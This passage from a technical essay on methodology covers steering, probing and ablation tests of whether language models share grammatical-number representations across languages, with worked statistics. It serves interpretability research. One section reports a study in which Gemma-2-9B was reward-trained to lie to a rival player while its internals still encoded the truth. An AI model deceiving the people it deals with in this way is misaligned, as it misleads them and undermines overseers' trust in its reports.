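Suppose $x_1$ encodes "more than one" and $x_2$ encodes "exactly two". In both English and Arabic, singular subjects are at (0, 0) and plural subjects are at (1, 0). Arabic dual subjects are at (1, 1). The English verb form depends only on $x_1$. The Arabic verb is singular when $x_1$ is below 0.5. Otherwise, it is dual if $x_2$ is above 0.5 and plural if not.

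Pushing an Arabic singular along the English direction, (1, 0), makes the verb plural, so if half of the test items ask for a dual verb, the English direction gets at most half of all items right. The Arabic direction from singular to dual, (1, 1), switches every English verb to the plural, because English ignores $x_2$. The researcher would record 100% from Arabic to English and 50% from English to Arabic, although the languages share $x_1$ completely. The Arabic direction from plural to dual, (0, 1), does nothing in English, which has no dual form.

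In the example, the solution is to test only the distinction that both languages make. Splitting the English-to-Arabic score by verb form would show the problem, with 100% for plurals and 0% for duals. Real models may not separate the categories this cleanly. Their representations of English sentences about "two boys" may well encode twoness somewhere, and an English plural direction estimated from many such sentences would then point partly towards the dual.

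The English past tense is so far a better-documented case of a missing category, as Zhang and colleagues found that its late inflection step is hardly used in Chinese. But they ablated components and did not steer one language with a direction from the other.

### Unequal training data

Scarce training data should weaken a language both as a source of directions and as a target for interventions. Its representations might be poorly formed, with noisier activations that lower the quality of its directions, and the later layers may respond less to an intervention in that language. Suppose direction quality falls to 0.6 and responsiveness to 0.5, while a well-resourced language has 1 for both and the concept is fully shared. Transfer into the weaker language is then 0.5 and transfer out of it is 0.6, so both are low and the gap is small. Scarcity would cause one-way transfer only if it damaged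 one role much more than the other.

Boguraev and colleagues expected exactly that, with common languages as strong sources and rare ones as strong targets. They estimated training data from the number of documents per language in mGPT's main web corpus:

| Correlation with amount of training text | Number agreement | Gender agreement | Filler-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
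| Receiving | 0.25 | 0.77 | −0.06 |

The effect on sending has the predicted sign but is weak in two of the three constructions. The prediction for receiving fails, because languages with more text received more transfer in both agreement tasks. For gender, training data seem to strengthen sending and receiving about equally, which fits the reasoning above. However, the sample consists mostly of widely spoken languages, so it provides little evidence about languages with very little text.

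Transfer may depend more on how well a model performs in the source language than on how much text in that language it was trained on. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) fine-tuned models to label the role of each sentence in a paper and tested them in other languages, without intervening on activations. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 0.642 when trained on Japanese and tested on Chinese, but 0.451 in the other direction. Transfer tended to be better when the model performed better within the source language. Japanese and English were strong sources in all four models, while French and Russian were among the weakest, even though both are plentiful on the web.

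As with noisy steering directions, this kind of asymmetry can arise without any difference in what the languages share. Rahbar's failed Hindi probe is the extreme case. Probes from other languages can still be informative about Hindi, so comparing transfer into and out of Hindi would suggest that transfer fails in one direction, when transfer out of Hindi simply couldn't be measured.

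## How to tell non-use from a badly designed intervention

If an English number direction leaves Hindi verbs unchanged, a researcher can run most of the checks from the earlier sections on a few hundred sentences. The checks work best in a fixed order, because an early failure makes the later results uninterpretable. For example, if the model can't inflect Hindi verbs, a direction's failure to change them is uninformative.

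### An ordered procedure

1. Test whether the model picks the right Hindi verb, scoring singular and plural subjects separately. This rules out a missing ability and reveals a score that has no room to move.
2. Refit a probe on Hindi activations at the chosen layer and token. If it works, number is present there.
3. Steer Hindi with its own number direction, estimated from other Hindi sentences. This positive control rules out a method that cannot change Hindi verbs at all.
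4. Replace the whole activation of a plural Hindi sentence with that of its singular version. An effect here rules out the wrong layer or token.
5. Compare the English direction with random directions that change the activation by the same amount. Without this baseline, the effect of any push could look like an effect of number.
6. Measure how far the altered activations lie from real Hindi ones, which detects most damage to the activation.
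7. Score the output language separately from the verb's number, so that a switch to English doesn't count as a failure to change the number.
8. Sweep the strength, to rule out a push that was too weak or so strong that it broke the output.
9. Ablate the shared subspace together with any suspected second copy of number, which rules out a backup that hides the effect.
10. Run the transfer from Hindi to English as well. If it works, the two languages' number directions are not simply unrelated.

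The checks up to whole-state patching involve only Hindi. If one fails, the researcher should change the construction, the site or the estimate before going on, because there is no reason to expect the English direction to work where Hindi's own activations do not.

A probe can easily succeed, so the probe check is informative mainly when it fails. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an AI agent would ask a clarifying question, and they were almost perfect. But on Qwen models, a baseline that had only the text of the prompt scored 0.93 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. A text baseline for grammatical number in Hindi would probably do just as well using noun endings.

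Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to which layer to intervene on. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B was about equally accurate at every layer, although the layers were not causally equivalent. In BAGEL, a probe worked at layers 21 to 26, but a one-dimensional intervention there had no detectable effect and a 16-dimensional one did no better than its control. Whole-state patching within Hindi is a better guide. The researcher should choose the layer using separate sentences, so that the choice doesn't depend on the result of the transfer test. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, warns against picking the layer where an intervention works and then reporting that it works there.

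Random directions may be too weak a baseline. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions in which an expert endorsed a wrong option, and three models then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models also explained their answers, and Eftekharizadeh tested whether a direction encoding the endorsed option affected the explanation. In the strongest case, this direction had a clearly larger effect than random directions with matched geometry, but a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect. The fitting procedure probably favours directions in which activations vary a lot, and later layers respond to those more than to random ones. A cross-lingual study can build the same baseline by shuffling the singular and plural labels of the English sentences and refitting the direction.

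The baseline also has to change the activation by the same amount as the tested intervention, and giving all directions equal length does not guarantee this. In an interchange intervention, the change is the difference between donor and base along the direction. If donor and base differ by 4 units along the number direction and by 0.3 along a random one, the random swap is less than a tenth of the size and will seem to do little for that reason alone.

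Eftekharizadeh advises against raising the intervention strength until the text changes, because that amounts to searching for a positive result. A sweep over strengths avoids this problem if the researcher fixes the range in advance, for example up to the strength at which Hindi's own direction works, and reports the whole curve.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises an older standard for interventions on grammar. A good intervention alters one factor, leaves the rest as intact as possible, and changes behaviour in the direction that linguistic theory predicts. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned the first two requirements into scores. They applied validation probes to the altered activations, having trained the probes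 on different data from those used to build the intervention. In their sentences, the subject's number was independent of the number of a distracting noun, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys", so a probe for one could not use the other as a clue.

Completeness measures how thoroughly the intervention changed the target property. For an intervention that tries to turn a singular into a plural,

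$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*),$$

where $\hat P$ is the validation probe's distribution over the values after the intervention, $P^*$ puts all the probability on the intended value, and $\delta$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences. If the probe gives the plural a probability of 0.9, the distance is 0.1 and completeness is 0.9.

For an intervention that removes the property, the ideal $P^*$ is uniform over its $k$ values, and the formula becomes

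$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P, P^*).$$

If the probe still gives 0.8 to the plural and 0.2 to the singular, the distance from an even split is 0.3, so completeness is $1 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.4$.

Selectivity measures how little another property changed:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P_{\text{other}}, P_{\text{other}})}{m}$$

Here $P_{\text{other}}$ is the probe's distribution for that property before the intervention, and $m$ is the largest distance that any distribution could have from it. If the probe for the distracting noun moves from 0.7 plural to 0.6 plural, the distance is 0.1, $m$ is 0.7 and selectivity is 0.86. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels, is a different quantity.)

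Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, $2cs/(c+s)$, or 0.88 in this example. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its reliability is near 0.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on subject-verb agreement in BERT, in English only. The table gives the scores in the final layer, at the strength where each method was most reliable.

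| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: pushes the activation across the boundaries of linear classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: follows the gradient of a neural probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack: the same, with a stronger search | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD: the same, in several small steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP: removes predictive directions one after another | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
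| RLACE: removes a small predictive subspace | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Increasing an intervention's strength made it more complete, but beyond some point selectivity fell and reliability stopped improving. No method was reliable at every layer. The gradient methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. More reliable methods also generally caused larger drops in BERT's agreement accuracy, which was 98.62% before any intervention.

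The low scores of INLP and RLACE may partly come from the measurement. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation across their decision boundaries instead of removing the component they use. Every real subject has grammatical number, so the validation probes were not trained on activations like the ones that removal produces. Canby and colleagues think this explains the gap in scores better than a flaw in any one method.

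The ranking of methods has not held up across models. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, computed the same scores on agreement sentences from the same Wikipedia corpus. AlterRep was more reliable than FGSM in Llama-3-8B-Instruct (0.77 versus 0.42) but less reliable in Pythia-70M (0.49 versus 0.61). The 2024 scores are therefore useful mainly as a demonstration of the method, and a cross-lingual study needs to measure reliability in its own model and probably in each language.

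Khorasani and colleagues' method scored highest on these sentences, at 0.87 and 0.89. It uses no probe and pushes the final activation along the gradient of the margin between the two verb forms. This controls the verb well but is a poor test of use, because at the last layer a strong enough push along this gradient always changes the verb, whether or not the model encodes number there.

A validation probe can also make an intervention look more complete than it is. Tiwari and colleagues found that an edit can change mainly the probe's reading, so it can leave untouched the copy of grammatical number that the verb depends on. Brinkmann and colleagues measured selectivity in the model's output by having it translate a sentence with and without the intervention, running the probes on both translations, and counting the pairs in which no other concept's label changed.

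For transfer from English to Hindi, the researcher should train the validation probes on Hindi and include language identity among the properties that should not change. If the English direction has a completeness of 0.3 in Hindi, it barely changed the encoding of number, so an unchanged verb is uninformative. If completeness is 0.95 and the verb still doesn't change, the null result is much better evidence that the verb does not depend on the encoding the probe detects.

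### Reporting a null result as a bound

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports a null result that is easy to overinterpret. In its game, the prompt states a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial still decoded the true bit perfectly. Jayabahu then steered along the probe's direction to see whether the model would tell rivals the truth, and 0 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

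If an intervention changes a share $p$ of outputs, the chance of observing no changes in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still 5% is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If steering changes no answers in 1,000 trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate of changed answers is 0.3%. For 100 trials, it is 3%. "Steering changed fewer than 0.3% of answers" is a stronger report than "steering had no effect" because a reader can compare it with the effect of a positive control.

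The limit holds for one condition at a time, and Jayabahu ran eight at these strengths. Dividing the 5% error rate by eight gives a limit of 0.5% for all eight together. Both limits also require independent trials. If 1,000 Hindi sentences come from ten templates and all the sentences from one template behave alike, the effective sample is ten and the limit for a single condition rises to 26%.

Another limitation was that the experiment could only detect increases in truthful answers, because the trained model never told rivals the truth even without steering. Jayabahu therefore also steered the original model, using only an instruction to make it deceive rivals. This model answered about 20% of rival trials truthfully, and the share stayed between 21.4% and 22.6% across an eightfold range of small steering strengths.

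At layer 32 of the instructed model, Jayabahu tried larger pushes, steering both ways along a probe's direction by up to 1.37 times the typical length of an activation. The probe that better decoded the truth on rival trials gave the weaker steering direction. On trials where the true bit was 1, it moved the share of truthful answers between 36.5% and 52.4%, while the direction from a probe fitted only on ally trials moved that share between 16.1% and 92.9%. The early null result was therefore specific to the first direction at the smaller strengths.

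Ablation didn't resolve the question either. Removing the probe's direction left behaviour unchanged, but a new probe still decoded the bit perfectly from the ablated activations. Jayabahu had decided in advance that the ablation would count only if a new probe scored 0.600 or less. Removing two or four directions at layer 32 lowered the scores to 0.600 and 0.591, which just met this threshold but were still above the 0.58 that probes reached on shuffled labels. The unchanged behaviour is therefore not evidence for or against use. Replacing the entire activation, however, flipped every answer, so later layers do depend on something at that site.

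### Equivalence tests and the number of languages

A researcher may want to claim that an intervention has the same effect in two conditions, or no effect worth mentioning. A non-significant difference doesn't support this claim, because a small or noisy study rarely finds significant differences. An equivalence test works differently:

1. Choose a margin before looking at the data, the largest difference that would not matter.
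2. Test whether the true difference is above the negative margin.
3. Test whether it is below the positive margin.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed.

With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins.

Jayabahu tested whether models trained to deceive and models instructed to deceive were equivalent within a margin of 0.05, using eight matched pairs. For the uncertainty of the answers, the difference was −0.003 and the test passed easily. For the cosine between two probe directions, the difference was 0.021 with an interval from −0.009 to 0.051, so the test narrowly failed (p = 0.056). A third measure was exactly 0.000 in both models of every pair, so the differences have no variance and the test is undefined. Because 0.000 is the bottom of that measure's scale, the tie is weak evidence that the models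 are the same.

When a claim covers languages in general, the languages are the units of analysis, as in Rahbar's permutation tests. If the effect varies between languages with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the 90% interval for the mean over $L$ languages has a half-width of about $t\,\sigma/\sqrt{L}$, where $t$ is the critical value for $L-1$ degrees of freedom. With $\sigma = 1$ nat, the half-width is 0.95 for 5 languages, 0.67 for 8, 0.42 for 17 and 0.28 for 36. Adding more sentences per language doesn't narrow the interval much, because it reduces the noise within each language but not the real differences between languages.

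Suppose the equivalence margin is 0.5 nats and the true average effect is zero. A study with eight languages would almost never establish equivalence, because its confidence interval is usually too wide to fit within the margins. A study with 17 languages would establish it about a quarter of the time, and one with about 36 would do so four times out of five. Most studies of transfer have between five and 17 languages. A claim about Hindi alone is much easier to support, because the sample size is then the number of Hindi sentences, not the number of languages.

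### When a sparse edit fails and a dense one works

Besides a sparse-autoencoder intervention, Qian and Scherrer tried patching Gemma-3-4B's activations and adding a single vector, the average difference between the successful and failing runs. At the layer where the switch to English begins, these dense interventions put 76 to 97% of outputs into English.

They then tried to produce the switch with features from a sparse autoencoder. They removed features associated with the failing run's language, added features associated with English, or did both, using three to seven features per layer after checking each feature's meaning by hand. The share of English outputs stayed at its baseline of 0 to 5%. The result was the same with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features, with up to 100 features, and at four times the normal strength.

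A study with only the sparse edits might have concluded that the model has no signal for English at that layer, but the dense vector shows that it does. The sparse edits failed partly because the dictionary captured this vector poorly. The 50 highest-ranked features accounted for 80% of its squared length at layer 13, but only 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, where the switch happens.

This problem can occur even when the reconstruction score is high. Suppose an activation has length 100 and the autoencoder reconstructs it with an error of length 5, a fidelity of 95%. If singular and plural sentences differ by a vector of length 4, the whole difference could lie in the error, and no edit to the features would change it. Fidelity was 90 to 96% in Qian and Scherrer's Gemma layers but only 26 to 55% in their Llama model, too low for them to run the test.

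A related result shows why a positive control has to involve the same distinction as the test. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features captured 91 to 95% of the difference between closely related target languages such as Norwegian and Swedish, yet editing features did not switch the output from one language to the other. Copying the whole activation switched only 6 to 7% of outputs, against a baseline of 0 to 3%. The sparse edit could hardly have done better than that, so its failure is not evidence against the features. At the same layer, copying an activation from a run that targets English switched 76% of outputs. A researcher who used English as the positive control would have wrongly concluded that the site was suitable for testing Norwegian and Swedish.

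### From patterns of results to conclusions

*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls a set of features sufficient if activating it improves reasoning in a low-resource language, and necessary if suppressing it harms reasoning in a high-resource one. Features can meet both criteria even if the model doesn't use them in the low-resource language, because necessity is tested only in the high-resource language. Showing that a model uses features in Hindi requires ablating them in Hindi, and the table below assumes this is where the ablation was done.

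| Pattern of results | Conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching changes the Hindi verb, but Hindi's own direction does not | The own-language control failed, so there is no evidence about transfer | Estimate the Hindi direction again, or increase the strength |
| Neither whole-state patching nor Hindi's own direction changes the verb | The layer or token is probably wrong | Move the intervention |
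| Ablating a subspace estimated from English damages Hindi, but steering along the English direction does nothing | The languages probably share the subspace but use different directions in it | Fit a rotation and test it on held-out values |
| Steering along the English direction works in Hindi, but ablating it does nothing | A backup is enough, or the push opens a dormant pathway | Ablate jointly, and test the parts of the direction separately |
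| Only joint ablation damages Hindi | Either copy of number is enough | Compare with joint ablation of random directions |
| Hindi to English works, English to Hindi fails, and the Hindi control works | The Hindi verb does not measurably depend on the English direction at this site | Ablate the part of the Hindi direction outside the English one |
| The margin between the verb forms falls, but no verb switches | Hindi responds to the direction, and the push is too small to flip the verb | Compare the margins with the random baseline |
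| The English direction does no more than one fitted to scrambled labels | The effect is not specific to number | Report an upper limit on the difference |
| A dense direction works, but an edit to sparse features fails | The chosen features miss the signal | Use the dense direction |

### The procedure applied to English and Hindi

In the constructed experiment, the English direction switched only 3 of 100 Hindi verbs. Suppose the researcher repeats it on 400 new Hindi sentences, each with a different plural subject, and changes the layer-12 activation at the last token before the verb. The researcher scores each sentence by its margin, the log-probability of *jāte* minus that of *jātā*. The margin averages 3.0 nats before any intervention. The researcher decides in advance to treat an effect as negligible if it is less than 10% of the effect of Hindi's own direction.

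| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Task | Right verb for 97% of plural and 95% of singular subjects |
| Refitted Hindi probe | 94% accuracy, and 51% with shuffled labels |
| Hindi's own direction | Margin falls by 2.9 nats, and 45% of verbs switch |
| Whole-state patching from the singular version | Margin falls by 5.6 nats, against 6.0 for changing the subject itself |
| English direction | Margin falls by 0.21 nats, and 11 of 400 verbs switch |
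| Random and scrambled-label directions of the same size | Margin falls by 0.15 and 0.18 nats, and 10 of 400 verbs switch in both cases |
| Distance to the nearest real Hindi activation | 1.1 times that of unaltered Hindi sentences |
| Output language | *jāte* and *jātā* together have a probability of 0.88 before and 0.87 after, and the English forms stay below 0.01 |
| Strength, up to twice the original | The English direction never beats the scrambled one by more than 0.1 nats |
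| Strength, four times the original | Margin falls by 1.4 nats, but the two Hindi forms drop to a total probability of 0.35 |
| Ablation in Hindi | Margin falls by 0.1 nats without the English direction, 2.4 without the part of the Hindi direction outside it, and 2.5 without both |
| Hindi direction in English | English margin falls by 2.6 nats, against 2.8 for English's own direction |

Random directions switch about as many verbs as the 3 that switched in the first experiment, so those 3 were not a weak form of transfer. The English direction lowers the margin by 0.03 nats more than the scrambled-label direction does (95% interval −0.06 to 0.12). The upper limit is about 4% of the effect of Hindi's own direction. The 90% interval, −0.05 to 0.11, lies well inside the researcher's chosen equivalence bounds of ±0.29, so the equivalence test succeeds.

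The ablations show no sign of a backup, because removing both parts has the same effect as adding up the effects of removing each one separately. The change at four times the original strength doesn't show that the intervention eventually worked, because the model was no longer producing a normal Hindi verb.

The researcher can now claim that in this model, at layer 12 and the last token before the verb, a push along the English number direction of up to twice the original size has at most about 4% of the effect of the Hindi direction on the choice between *jāte* and *jātā*. The ablations also support the claim that this choice depends on a part of the Hindi number direction that lies outside the English one. The data do not support the claim that the model ignores number in Hindi, since pushing along the Hindi direction affects the verb form. They also do not support the claim that the languages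 have separate mechanisms for number, since the Hindi direction works in English and the languages may share mechanisms at other layers.

### What the procedure cannot settle

Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a failed intervention supports only the conclusion that use is "not established" for that particular intervention, site, measurement and strength. This is the right default when controls are missing. With a working positive control and an upper limit on the effect size, a researcher can also rule out effects larger than that limit, but only at the site tested.

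The verb could still depend on the English direction at another token or layer. In the example, the subject noun keeps its own activation, and an attention head above layer 12 could take grammatical number from there along the English direction. An intervention at the last token would not affect that route. Qian and Scherrer note the same limitation in their own experiments, which changed one token at one layer. A signal could be spread over several tokens or layers so that no single change has an effect, and testing every combination is not feasible. For the same reason, joint ablation rules out only the backups that the researcher thought to ablate.

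The result also applies only to the kinds of sentence tested. In the example, the verb agrees with the subject, but in Hindi sentences about completed actions, a transitive verb usually agrees with its object, and the model may handle those sentences differently. The English direction might also matter for subjects that are plural out of respect or that join two nouns with "and".

The average over the 400 sentences can also hide a few exceptions. If the English direction had an effect of 2.9 nats on 4 sentences, as large as that of Hindi's own direction, and no effect on the other 396, the average would be 0.03 nats, which is what the researcher measured. Plotting the effect for each sentence would reveal such a group, and the researcher could then test whether the pattern holds in new sentences of the same kind.
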